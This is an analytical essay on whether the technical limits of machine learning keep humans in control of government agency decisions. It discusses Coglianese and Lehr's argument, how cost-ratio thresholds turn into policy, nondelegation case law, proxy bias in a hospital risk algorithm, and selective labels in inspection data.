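# Do the technical limits of machine learning keep humans in control of government decisions?

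## The claim that machine learning will not lead to a runaway government

Government agencies do most of the daily work of a modern state. A legislature passes a statute in general terms and gives an agency the power to carry it out. In adjudication, the agency makes a decision about one person, firm or site, such as whether a claimant gets a disability benefit, a pilot gets a licence, or a pipeline must shut down. In rulemaking, it sets a rule that binds many people or firms at once, such as a limit on emissions. Agencies also choose whom to inspect or audit, because they never have the staff to check everyone, and American courts largely leave that choice to them.

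Agencies now use learning systems for some of this work. A learning system is software that turns inputs into outputs in a way derived from data, rather than by rules that a programmer wrote. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr of the University of Pennsylvania collected early American examples in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). The Postal Service uses such software to read handwritten zip codes. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, began using it in 2001 to predict fraud in tax returns and select cases for human review. The Environmental Protection Agency developed ToxCast, which predicts which of tens of thousands of chemicals are toxic, so that its staff know which to test first.

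Coglianese and Lehr expected agencies to go much further than this, but this did not worry them much. They wrote that machine learning "will not lead to a runaway government", meaning one in which complete power to regulate or adjudicate has passed to systems that humans have little control over. They argued that the technology's limits make such a transfer impossible.

### How programmers fit a system to examples

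Coglianese and Lehr explain machine learning with the task of reading handwritten digits. Programmers begin with a large set of images and label each one with the correct digit. They then choose an objective function, the numerical measure that the system must maximize or minimize. For digits, this is accuracy, such as how often the system classifies a handwritten two as a two. The software makes repeated passes through the images. On each pass, it classifies them by some mathematical description of their shapes, compares the results with the labels, and adjusts the description to reduce the error rate. It may learn, for example, that a semicircle at the top of the figure is a good sign of a two, even though no programmer wrote that rule.

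In older statistical methods such as regression, the analyst first writes an equation specifying which variables matter and how they combine, then estimates the size of each effect. In machine learning, the analyst leaves the form of the equation open. This often makes the forecasts more accurate, but nobody can infer causes from them. For example, a forecast of fewer crimes among older people does not show that ageing makes people commit fewer crimes.

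Coglianese and Lehr argue that people find government use of machine-learning systems alarming because of three properties. The systems are self-learning, so no human specifies how each variable counts towards the result. They are also opaque. A random forest, one common method, averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees, and studying a single tree reveals nothing about how the whole forest arrives at a forecast. Finally, the systems are fast enough that an output can take effect before any official has thought about it.

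The authors combine the three in an imagined case. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, a federal agency, has few inspectors to monitor many thousands of miles of pipeline. It had explored using regression to predict accidents, which would limit it to a dozen or so variables chosen by its analysts. A machine learning system could use hundreds, including information from the operators' tax returns. With live data from remote sensors, it could also predict an imminent failure and send a shut-off order to the operator's computers without human involvement.

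### The alarm that the argument answered

Some of the alarm about artificial intelligence in 2017 was sweeping. Coglianese and Lehr quote the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who called it the "biggest existential threat", and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who thought that it could end the human race. They also faced a more exact critic, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, and took from him the term "cyberdelegation", meaning the reliance on computer programs to make government decisions. Cuéllar had spoken in 2016 at the annual dinner of the research programme on regulation that Coglianese directs, and the series *Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative State* (2016), in The Regulatory Review, grew out of that speech.

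In *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016), Cuéllar worried mostly about slow change. People who agree on a general goal, such as safe food at a reasonable cost, seldom agree on exactly what a program should maximise. Replacing human judgement may remove habits of mind that look like bias but serve a purpose, such as giving extra weight to an individual's story. More software gives attackers more openings. Officials who cannot explain a decision cannot debate it with the public. Cuéllar added that all this would be hard to reverse, since an agency that relies on a system loses the expertise it would need to work without one, and responsibility becomes divided between the agency's leaders and the software's designers.

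In his first essay for The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar imagined "sleek black boxes" that begin by helping judges with disability claims and then displace supervisors, division heads and eventually the administrators. No one in that story ever hands over complete power. A proof that complete power can never pass to machines is therefore a better reply to Musk than to Cuéllar. Cuéllar later returned to the subject with the legal scholar Aziz Huq.

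### Informing a decision and making it

Much depends on how an agency uses a system's output. The output can inform an official who makes the decision (supportive use), or it can be the decision itself (determinative use). Coglianese and Lehr consider both uses for three types of agency action and find that only two of the six combinations raise a serious question of administrative law.

| | Matters within the agency's discretion, such as whom to inspect | Adjudication | Rulemaking |
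|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive use | No special concern | No special concern | No special concern |
| Determinative use | No special concern | "Adjudicating by algorithm": an automatic order to shut a pipeline | "Rulemaking by robot": automatic traffic signals |

Coglianese and Lehr reason that an official who consults a forecast is doing nothing new, and that an agency that may lawfully pick inspection sites by flipping a coin may also pick them by a better method. This is sound as law, but they have sorted the uses by whether a court would review them, which is a poor guide to whether people control them. Suppose a city's software picks every restaurant for inspection and no official looks at the list. The table treats this use as harmless, though the software has in effect decided which kitchens nobody checks. The line between the table's two rows, determinative and supportive uses, is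 also unclear, and Coglianese and Lehr themselves cite Cuéllar's remark that it is difficult to police. If an official signs every output without reading it, a determinative use will look on paper like a supportive one.

They had one working example of rulemaking by machine, the traffic signals of Los Angeles. A red light is a small rule because it binds everyone who wants to drive through a junction at that moment. Street sensors feed data to a central system, which sets the lights. No human determines when a given light turns red, and in their view no official can really explain why it turned red at that moment.

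Los Angeles's traffic signals are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of machine learning. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Los Angeles, adaptive signal control systems improved travel time* (2007), the city deployed its adaptive system at 375 intersections between 1999 and 2001. The system estimates demand from detectors in the road and resets the signal timing every cycle. Travel time improved by 13 percent and delay fell by 21 percent. A formula that engineers wrote by hand could do all of this, and an engineer could then explain any red light. Nettler (2012), in *There are 4,114 Intersections in LA, and He Controls Them All*, described the system as learning from its growing store of past traffic patterns but, as his title suggests, assumed that an engineer was in charge.

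### The argument in steps

Coglianese and Lehr make their case at several points in a long article, partly in reply to the constitutional objection that Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power to a machine. In order, the steps are these:

1. A learning system does not choose its own objective function. People choose the goal, the data and the options, and they decide how outputs turn into government action.
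2. For many rules the data are too thin. Past data come from a world without the proposed rule, and regulators seldom understand a complex industry well enough to simulate what is missing (the authors work through an imagined simulation by a workplace-safety regulator).
3. The weightiest decisions involve uncertainties and value judgements that nobody can write into an objective function. A system can inform such decisions but cannot make them.
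4. Officials can reject a rule that a system has selected, alter the system's specification, or "pull the plug" on it.
5. Complete power to regulate or adjudicate therefore never passes to systems that humans hardly control.

Coglianese and Lehr call these limits technical, but the premises are of very different kinds. That people choose the objective function is close to true by definition, and they more or less present it that way. The thinness of data is an empirical matter that varies by field. They accept that researchers could simulate the spread of infection in a hospital, where there are few actors and the routes of transmission are well known, and they note that some experts thought stock markets could be simulated too. On value judgements, Bell (2021), writing about agencies in *Daedalus*, likewise held that machine learning cannot resolve normative questions and is less useful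 for estimating what an intervention will cause.

Officials can reject an output or shut the system down because the law requires an official's approval and someone in the agency is in a position to withhold it, not because of a technical limit. Coglianese and Lehr write that humans keep ultimate control "as long as" a human must sign or approve the rules, but a legislature could drop that requirement. American courts also do not usually check what lies behind a signature. In *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, Cuéllar notes that since *Morgan v. United States* they have declined to probe how an agency head reached a decision, and he suggests that they should now ask whether officials recognise the risks of relying on techniques too complex for them to understand.

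The argument also has a gap, because thin data and contested values mainly limit the use of machine learning in rulemaking. In adjudication, Coglianese and Lehr explain, a forecast above some threshold can itself be the decision, and they expect such decisions to affect people's lives and livelihoods. They also found it quite imaginable that agencies would automate the whole process for routine rules, which make up most rules. For a benefit claim or a pilot's licence, then, the conclusion depends only on people having chosen the system's goal and being able to switch the system off.

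Coglianese and Lehr concede that speed weakens the second of these supports. When a system changes the rules of a securities market in fractions of a second, officials may have no practical way to watch the outputs and step in. They reply that officials could still disable or modify the system afterwards, and that such systems are in most instances only measuring tools, like the thermometers food inspectors use to check fish. The comparison is not very convincing, because an inspector who doubts a thermometer can use a second one, but if an agency shuts a pipeline because of a forecast, nobody can observe whether the pipeline would have burst.

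### What the conclusion could mean

How reassuring the argument is depends on how its last step is read. Taken literally, it means that no system can hold all of a state's regulatory power. That is very likely true, but systems could still hold a great deal of it. The step could also mean that humans always make some of the choices behind a system's decisions, which the premise about objective functions does establish. A citizen would be reassured only by a stronger claim, that humans keep meaningful control. This requires that the officials who answer for a system know enough to judge its decisions, can change or stop them, and do so when they should.

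Coglianese and Lehr state their conclusion in its literal form, which includes the word "complete", but in places they write as though they had shown the demanding form. They say that oversight and direction of the government "will remain in human hands" and that the routine applications "will ultimately remain under human control". Their premises do not establish this, as their own pipeline case shows. The pipeline agency's leaders could choose the objective function, approve the data and set the risk level at which the system sends a shut-off order. They could still write the safety rules themselves and be able to turn the system off. Humans would then have made many choices, and no machine would hold all regulatory power. But if the engineers who could once assess a pipeline's condition had retired, orders went out by the hundred, and nobody reviewed one unless an operator sued, no official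 would control which pipelines shut down, even though every premise of the 2017 argument would still hold.

A defender could answer that agency heads have never controlled most of what happens in their name. They rely on thousands of subordinates whose work they do not read, and the law allows this as long as they can override that work. Coglianese (2021) makes this comparison in a talk at Harvard, where he describes existing procedures as "human algorithms" with limits of their own. The comparison is a good reason not to hold software to a standard that no bureaucracy meets. But it does not show that agency heads can supervise software the way they supervise people, because a supervisor can ask a subordinate for reasons, and the subordinate's knowledge stays within the agency.

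Coglianese's other writings put more weight on how officials behave. *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr's short summary of the 2017 article, already describes machine learning as useful when responsible officials deploy it appropriately. *Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, concludes that both the promise and the legality of automation depend on responsible decisions about when and how to use it. This position is more cautious than the claim about runaway government and easier to defend. It also means that the limits of the technology alone cannot keep humans in control of government decisions.

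### Knowledge, power and use

Whether officials have meaningful control of a particular system depends on what they know, what they can do, and whether they do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) helps make these three tests more exact. Under its definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access, which corresponds to the first test, means knowing enough about the system, its state and the likely results of intervening. Causal power, which corresponds to the second, is the ability to influence the system in ways that matter. Self-control and fitting intentions together affect whether she uses that power.

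Opacity alone does not mean that officials fail the test of knowledge. Coglianese and Lehr point out that analysts know the objective function and the mathematics, and can measure error rates on test data, but lack an intuitive account of why a particular case came out as it did. An official might judge a system well enough by its errors, if someone has measured them properly. The loss of expertise inside the agency may be the more serious problem. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that this loss threatens the whole institution, because expertise is what justifies giving agencies power. They still want agencies to adopt new tools, but only those that strengthen the grounds of their authority.

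An off switch is not enough to give an official control over a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes an overseer's capacity to act, which includes authority and skill, from how feasible it is to act in a given situation, which depends on how often she must intervene, how much effort it takes, and what harm a delay would do. The head of a benefits office may have full legal authority to switch off its software but be unable to do so in practice because nobody is left who could process the claims by hand.

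Officials can also have the knowledge and the power to act but not use them. Under the 2024 definition, an overseer who will not make the effort that a risk calls for is ineffective, whatever else she has. The software's designers can only partly address this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, but acknowledges that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

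None of the tests has a fixed pass mark. The 2024 definition relies on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and under it the same oversight may be effective in one setting and not in another. Traffic control in Los Angeles shows how little oversight may be enough. The city's centre managed 118 signals in 1984 and manages 4,850 today, according to the city's transportation department (LADOT), so nobody could choose the colour of each light. But LADOT says engineers see traffic conditions on their screens, get automatic alerts when something is abnormal and can check through cameras. Staff also program special timing for big events at places such as Dodger Stadium, according to LADOT (2018). If this account is right, the engineers know enough, are able to intervene and do so. Supervision from a distance is adequate for traffic lights because a badly timed red light usually delays a driver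 by only a minute or two, but it would hardly be adequate for an automatic order that stops someone's disability benefit.

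## Setting the goal: how a statute becomes an objective function

The safest premise of the 2017 argument is that people choose a learning system's goal. How much control this gives them depends on what the choice involves. Legislatures write statutes in words such as "hazardous" or "disabled", while a learning system needs a number to maximize or minimize. Somebody has to turn the words into a number, and then turn the system's output into an order that takes effect, and the statute leaves most of the decisions in this process open.

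### From the statute to the shut-off order

A statute might let the agency in Coglianese and Lehr's hypothetical pipeline system shut any pipeline that is hazardous to life, property or the environment. No sensor measures hazard, so the agency's staff must pick an observable outcome, such as a rupture within the next thirty days. That outcome covers less than the statute does, because a slow leak under a school may be more hazardous than a rupture in a desert, and a thirty-day window leaves out corrosion that will take a year to eat through the steel.

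To fit the system, the staff then need records of past ruptures. If they have only the accident reports that operators filed, a reported rupture becomes their proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome the law addresses. Every rupture that an operator did not report will enter the data as a month without a rupture.

The staff must next choose an objective function. A common one takes the difference between the probability the system gave and the outcome (1 for a reported rupture, 0 for none), squares it, and averages the squares over every segment and month in the records. Minimising this average yields a probability of failure for each segment, but the staff must still decide how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless shutdown, turn that comparison into a threshold, and specify the order that applies when a probability crosses it. They must also decide whether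 the valve closes at once or after a warning, and who may open it again.

The threshold follows from the costs by simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a segment will fail if it stays open. Let c_false be the cost of shutting a segment that would have held, and c_miss the cost of leaving open a segment that fails. Suppose also that correct decisions cost nothing and that a shutdown always prevents the failure. Shutting the segment then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_false, because it is a mistake only if the segment would have held. Leaving it open has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Shutting is the cheaper choice whenever

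p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed failure is relative to a false shutdown. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If it is 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7 percent.

### The policy in the cost ratio

In an invented example, a system rates 1,000 pipeline segments. It gives 900 of them a 2 percent probability of failure, 80 a 10 percent probability, and the other 20 a 30 percent probability. If these probabilities are right and nobody acts, about 32 segments will fail.

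| Cost of a missed failure, in false shutdowns | Threshold | Segments closed | Failures prevented | Needless shutdowns | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 100 | 14 | 86 | 18 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 32 | 968 | 0 |

Every row uses the same data, software and forecasts. An agency that moves from a ratio of 5 to a ratio of 20 closes 80 more segments, which prevents eight more failures and causes 72 more needless shutdowns, or nine for each failure prevented. More data would not show whether this is a good trade, because that depends on how one weighs an explosion against towns without gas in January. The ratio determines the policy, so a person who chose the objective function without thinking about the ratio has not chosen the policy.

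A single ratio is also too simple for a real network. A rupture near a hospital is worse than one in an empty field, and a shutdown does more harm in winter than in summer. The agency could weight these harms separately for each segment, but its staff would then have to write down how much worse a rupture or shutdown is on one segment than on another, in numbers that people living nearby could read.

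Coglianese and Lehr describe the ratio as an unambiguous statement of how an agency values its errors. They ask who should have the power to set it, whether the public should take part, and whether moral judgements can be turned into such a number at all. In a footnote they add that an agency could set the ratio for its own convenience. If hearings are expensive, it could make the system err in whichever direction leads to fewer of them.

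The ratio can also be hard to find. Programmers can apply it after the forecast, as in the table, or build it into the objective function by penalising each missed failure 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The second method inflates the scores, so a segment whose true probability of failure is 10 percent would score about 69 percent, and one at 2 percent would score about 29. A cut-off of 50 percent then closes the same 100 segments as before. To the official who approves it, 50 percent may look like a neutral standard of "more likely than not", though the 20-to-1 weighting is built into the scores. If a colleague later mistakes the scores for probabilities and applies the 4.8 percent threshold, every segment in the network will close.

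### An objective function as an "intelligible principle"

Coglianese and Lehr argue that the need for an objective function helps rulemaking by machine satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing on the legislative power that the American Constitution gives it. Congress may still leave agencies considerable discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and courts have accepted statutes that told an agency to act in the "public interest". Coglianese and Lehr reason that if such vague words are enough, an objective function must be enough too, because it states a precise and measurable goal in mathematical form. They also expect that if Congress knowingly authorised rulemaking by machine, it would give clearer guidance than usual because it would understand that the machine needs it.

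This reasoning is weak because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress, while the objective function will normally come from the agency. The paper itself says it is more likely that Congress will delegate power to an agency head in ordinary terms, and that the agency head will then adopt a learning system. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can cure an unlawfully vague statute by adopting a narrower reading of it. An agency's precise code therefore cannot make up for missing guidance in the statute. Most such delegations would survive a challenge anyway, because courts tolerate vague statutes.

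A precise statute can also give an agency little guidance. The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount from telecommunications carriers to pay for it. The challengers wanted a numerical limit. The Court answered that a statute could set a limit of $5 trillion and still leave the FCC with boundless power. The word "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the FCC must collect enough to fund the subsidies but not much more.

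An objective function can likewise be exact without settling the decision. Suppose Congress told the pipeline agency to minimise the weighted sum of missed failures and false shutdowns, but left the weights to the agency. The instruction would be mathematically proper, but depending on the weights it chose, the agency could close none of the 1,000 segments, 20, 100, or all of them.

The 2017 argument is stronger on another part of the test. The Supreme Court also asks whether courts and the public can tell if the agency has followed the law, and publishing the objective function with its weights would help them tell. Cuéllar and Huq (2022) make a good case in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* that writing a cost function forces an agency to state its goal explicitly, which lets the public see how the agency trades one aim against another. They also imagine legislatures enacting the algorithm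 itself, for example a pollution standard that adjusts as factories change their behaviour. Congress would then set the objective function, so the objection from *Whitman* would no longer apply. But they concede that legislators would have to trust the engineers who wrote it, and that a law that updates itself might let a majority keep governing long after it has left office.

### Thermometers and audience ratings

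The other legal argument compares learning systems to thermometers. Coglianese and Lehr support it with *Prometheus Radio Project v. F.C.C.* (2004), in which a federal appeals court considered the FCC's limits on how many radio stations one company may own in a market. The FCC used market measurements from Arbitron, a private ratings company, and the challengers called this an unlawful delegation. The court disagreed because Arbitron only supplied a way of measuring concentration, and the FCC alone still judged whether a combination of stations served the public interest. By analogy, if an agency supplies the possible rules and the objective function, a system that picks the best rule is only measuring.

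The analogy holds for part of the pipeline system. Estimating that a segment has a 10 percent chance of failing is like a loose measurement, since two competent teams using different records could reach different figures for the same pipe. Deciding that 10 percent is too much is a judgement about acceptable risk, the kind of decision the FCC kept for itself. The agency's leaders are in the FCC's position if they set the cost ratio knowingly. But if the ratio came with the software, the judgement is built into the instrument, and the reasoning in *Prometheus* no longer supports using it.

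The ruling on the subsidy fund shows how little an agency must do to keep the final say in law. A private non-profit company runs the fund day to day and projects its expenses each quarter. The challengers invoked the private nondelegation doctrine, which restricts private actors' ability to exercise congressional power, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* explains. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement because the company is subordinate to the FCC, which reviews the figures and can revise them. After the result is published, the FCC has 14 days to make further changes, and if it makes none, the law deems the result approved.

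This is good support for the 2017 view that a retained power to say no is legally enough. It is less reassuring about actual control, because fourteen days of silence can mean either that officials checked the figures and agreed or that nobody looked. Officials could reverse an automatic shut-off order only after the gas had stopped, and the ruling does not settle whether a court would accept that as final authority.

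### The law after *Loper Bright* and *Consumers' Research*

When Coglianese and Lehr wrote, courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*. This mattered for subdelegation, the passing of power within an agency. Statutes commonly empower "the Secretary" or "the Administrator" to act, so somebody harmed by an automatic order could argue that Congress meant a person to act. Coglianese and Lehr replied by comparing machine learning to subordinates, whose work an agency head can override. They also doubted that a court applying *Chevron* could call an agency's choice of machine learning unreasonable, though they warned that the rules on deference might change.

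In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told courts to decide for themselves what statutes mean. A court can now decide whether "the Secretary may order" covers an order that no official saw, and whether a 4.8 percent chance of a reported rupture is what Congress meant by "hazardous". A statute may still give an agency discretion, for instance through a word such as "appropriate". In that case the court fixes the limits of the discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. An agency with a broad statute could therefore still choose a ratio of 20, but it should expect to explain why it did not choose 5.

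The 2017 prediction has held up on the constitutional side. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the latest challenge failed by six votes to three. In dissent, according to the same summary, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the subsidy statute as closer to a "blank check" and asked the Court to look for tests beyond the intelligible principle.

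The majority repeated that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. According to commentary on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, lower courts are likely to develop this point. The requirement would matter little for a system that controls traffic signals and more for one that rewrites trading rules for the whole securities market. Neither ruling involved a learning system, so we can only infer how courts would apply them to one.

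A system may pass the nondelegation test even though nobody controls it. Every federal statute the Supreme Court has examined under the doctrine since 1935 has passed, including some that gave agencies very little direction, so passing is almost no evidence of who makes the decisions that follow. Cases where people wrote down a goal and a system pursued it are better evidence.

### Proxies that miss the aim

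The best-known measured example is commercial software that a large American teaching hospital used to find patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified those at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of patients who had the same score, using the scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

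At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input, and it was about equally accurate for both groups at predicting medical costs, which was the task its designers had set. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the software rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

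The case met every condition that the 2017 argument requires. People had chosen the goal, the data and the thresholds, and doctors had a say above the lower threshold. Cost even seemed a reasonable choice, since sick people do cost more and insurers keep good records of spending. A pipeline agency could easily make a similar mistake if it measured hazard by dollars of property damage. Its system would then rate a pipe under expensive houses as more dangerous than an identical pipe under cheap ones.

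A defender of the argument can reply that people found the bad specification and changed it, as Coglianese and Lehr said they could. When the researchers trained a version of the model to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring 3 percent rose from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. They then worked with the software's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent in a national set of about 3.7 million patients.

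This reply is strong, but it depends on conditions that many agencies will not meet. The researchers could show that cost was a poor proxy only because they had an independent measure of illness for the same patients. They also had the scores, which outsiders rarely see for commercial software. An agency without a second measure of its aim has nothing to check the proxy against, and its system will look accurate as long as it predicts the proxy well.

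### Goals that nobody can write down in full

A better proxy would not help if the aim itself cannot be fully described. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this objection in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what the parties should do in every circumstance. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an objective function is incomplete for much the same reasons.

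"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designer did not think to mention a vase in its path, so the robot knocks the vase over if that is the quickest route. A human worker whose contract paid only for moved boxes would walk around it, because workers, employers and courts all read a contract together with many unwritten norms. The contract can be short because those norms fill its gaps. A machine has no access to them unless somebody builds that access in.

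Statutes have gaps of this kind too, and officials routinely fill them. If an inspector is about to close a pipeline during a cold spell and learns that it heats a hospital, she will call the hospital first. The objective function described earlier, an average of squared forecasting errors, has no term for harm to the hospital. Programmers could add a rule about hospitals, but a rule covers only cases that somebody foresaw, so someone would also have to think of dialysis clinics, prisons and the power station that runs the water pumps.

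Coglianese and Lehr claim that the most important decisions stay with humans because their goals are hard to specify, but this is only a partial answer. They also accept Cuéllar's point that an agency may struggle to agree on what a program should maximise. But an agency under pressure to automate need not wait for agreement. It can adopt whatever goal it can measure with its existing data, and then hand the machine a decision whose purpose that goal only partly captures.

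Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take a more useful remedy from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards may work better. An agency could likewise give the score less weight where it captures less of the statute's aim, for example by letting the score trigger an inspection instead of a shutdown. Systems that accept goals in ordinary words may also narrow the gap between the score and the statute's aim, though they have their own problems.

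Human officials also chase targets and apply rules in absurdly literal ways. But they can notice the hospital, and a specification can leave room for them to do so only if its writers decide to.

### Who writes the specification

The choice of proxy, ratio and threshold may be made by someone far from the top of the agency. Coglianese and Lehr's warning about this is in tension with their general confidence. Agencies often leave statistical work to lower-level analysts. If they do the same with learning systems, Coglianese and Lehr wrote, the senior officials who answer to the public may not understand critical details, and the analysts may make choices with far-reaching effects without realising it. They urged agencies to pay attention to who "actually wields algorithm-specifying power".

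Coglianese and Lehr connected the warning to a 2001 proposal by David Barron and Elena Kagan, then law professors, that courts should defer more to decisions an agency's head had personally made than to those of subordinates. They thought that under this approach a system might deserve closer scrutiny if only junior staff had set its objective function. Courts never adopted the proposal, and *Loper Bright* has since ended the form of deference it was meant to limit, so the law gives agency heads no special reward for specifying the objective function themselves.

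Cuéllar and Huq write that when judgement moves to the design stage, a human always still exercises it about goals and data, but "she may simply not be visible". She also decides in advance and in general, without the facts of a particular case. In their example, a system assigns refugees to places to live. Its engineers will probably know little about being a refugee, and their blind spots will enter the law without being visible to the people affected.

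Often the designer does not work for the government. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger examine how agencies buy many of their learning systems under procedures meant for purchases. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, hear objections and give reasons when it makes a rule, but it does none of this for the design choices in software it buys, even though choices about goals or acceptable risk are policy choices. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency that leaves such choices to a contractor, without reasons or a record, could be challenged for acting arbitrarily. They want agencies to deliberate over these choices as policy, with public participation, and to require designs that expose the settings that carry value judgements and let officials contest them.

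Private design also weakens the 2017 legal argument. Coglianese and Lehr distinguished delegation to machines from delegation to private companies because a machine has no self-interest, but they said this holds only if authorised officials specify the machine's objective. A pipeline contractor that feared blame for an explosion, and paid nothing for needless shutdowns, would have a strong reason to set the cost ratio high. The public might have trouble finding out. Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to disclose objective functions, but freedom-of-information law, they explain, may let a contractor keep its optimisation methods secret as commercial information.

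A reasonable reply is that governments have always bought expertise, and nobody expects a minister to design a bridge. An agency can also write the cost ratio into the contract. Or it can go further and establish the automated system and its parameters through rulemaking, an option Coglianese and Lehr mention. In the invented example, the agency would publish a proposal saying that it considers a missed failure 20 times as bad as a false shutdown, and that it expects to close about 100 segments in every 1,000, about 86 of them needlessly. Operators, gas customers and people who live beside the pipes could then object before any valve closed. Officials who did this and took the responses seriously would control the policy, even if they never looked at an individual order.

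However, the software will run just as well if nobody at the agency has considered the ratio. Many standard programs use a 50 percent threshold for classification unless someone changes the setting, which amounts to treating a burst pipeline as no worse than a needless shutdown. With the invented figures, that default would leave all 1,000 segments open.

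## Data: what past decisions cannot show

A threshold of 4.8 percent is useful only if the probabilities that staff compare with it are roughly right. Those probabilities come from the agency's records, which largely result from its own earlier decisions. The records leave out cases nobody examined and do not show what would have happened if the agency had decided differently. Conditions may also have changed since officials collected them. Coglianese and Lehr listed too little data as a limit on machine learning in government, but they were thinking mainly of untried rules, for which programmers would have to simulate the data. An agency can also lack the records it needs for inspections and benefit claims, even if it has millions of others.

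### Sites that nobody inspected

Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 sites. Its inspectors visit the 1,000 that look most suspicious to them and find violations at 200. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,000 sites break the rules. It could be 2 percent or 10 percent.

| Violation rate at uninspected sites | Violations there | Violations at all sites | Share that inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
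| 2% | 180 | 380 | 53% |
| 10% | 900 | 1,100 | 18% |

In the first case the inspectors choose sites well and catch more than half of all violations. In the second they miss more than four in five. The agency's files would be the same in both cases. From the files alone, the violation rate across all 10,000 sites could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every uninspected site complies, to 92 percent, if none does. Inspecting the same 1,000 sites every year would not narrow that range.

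Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, a label being the outcome that a system learns to predict. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe it as a selection bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. In the usual example, bail, a court finds out whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime only if it releases him. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier bail decisions therefore remove from the record outcomes that risk-assessment software is supposed to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only in cases that the agency chose to investigate.

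Programmers have two easy ways to deal with the 9,000 missing labels, and both are bad. They can train the system only on the inspected sites, but it then learns which signs distinguish violators from other places that already looked suspicious, and those signs may mean little elsewhere. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive solution and studies what happens when the system's own decisions affect later data. Alternatively, programmers can count every uninspected site as compliant, but the system will then learn to imitate the inspectors. If the inspectors never visited bakeries, it will rate bakeries as safe.

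A more careful programmer might give extra weight to inspected sites that resemble uninspected ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such standard corrections often fail, even if the inspectors relied only on the files. If the inspectors skipped every bakery, there is no inspected bakery to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with experts' judgement where the experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it copies any mistake they all make.

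The problem is harder if the inspectors knew things that never reached the files, such as a tip from a worker. Two sites that look identical on paper may then differ greatly, in ways that led the inspectors to visit only one of them. For such decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers. To get a single answer, it has to assume that chance alone determined which of two similar-looking cases was labeled, and that every kind of case had some chance of being labeled.

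Differences between officials can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one official might have labelled a case that another left unlabelled. Suppose the agency splits its 10,000 sites at random between two inspectors. The first visits 300 of her 5,000 and finds 90 violations, and the second visits 700 of his and finds 110. If he would have visited every site that she would, his 400 extra visits found only 20 more violations, a rate of 5 percent. The rate is probably lower still among sites that neither would visit, but only if both are good at judging which sites are likely to have violations. The comparison provides no direct evidence about those unvisited sites, which make up 86 percent of the total.

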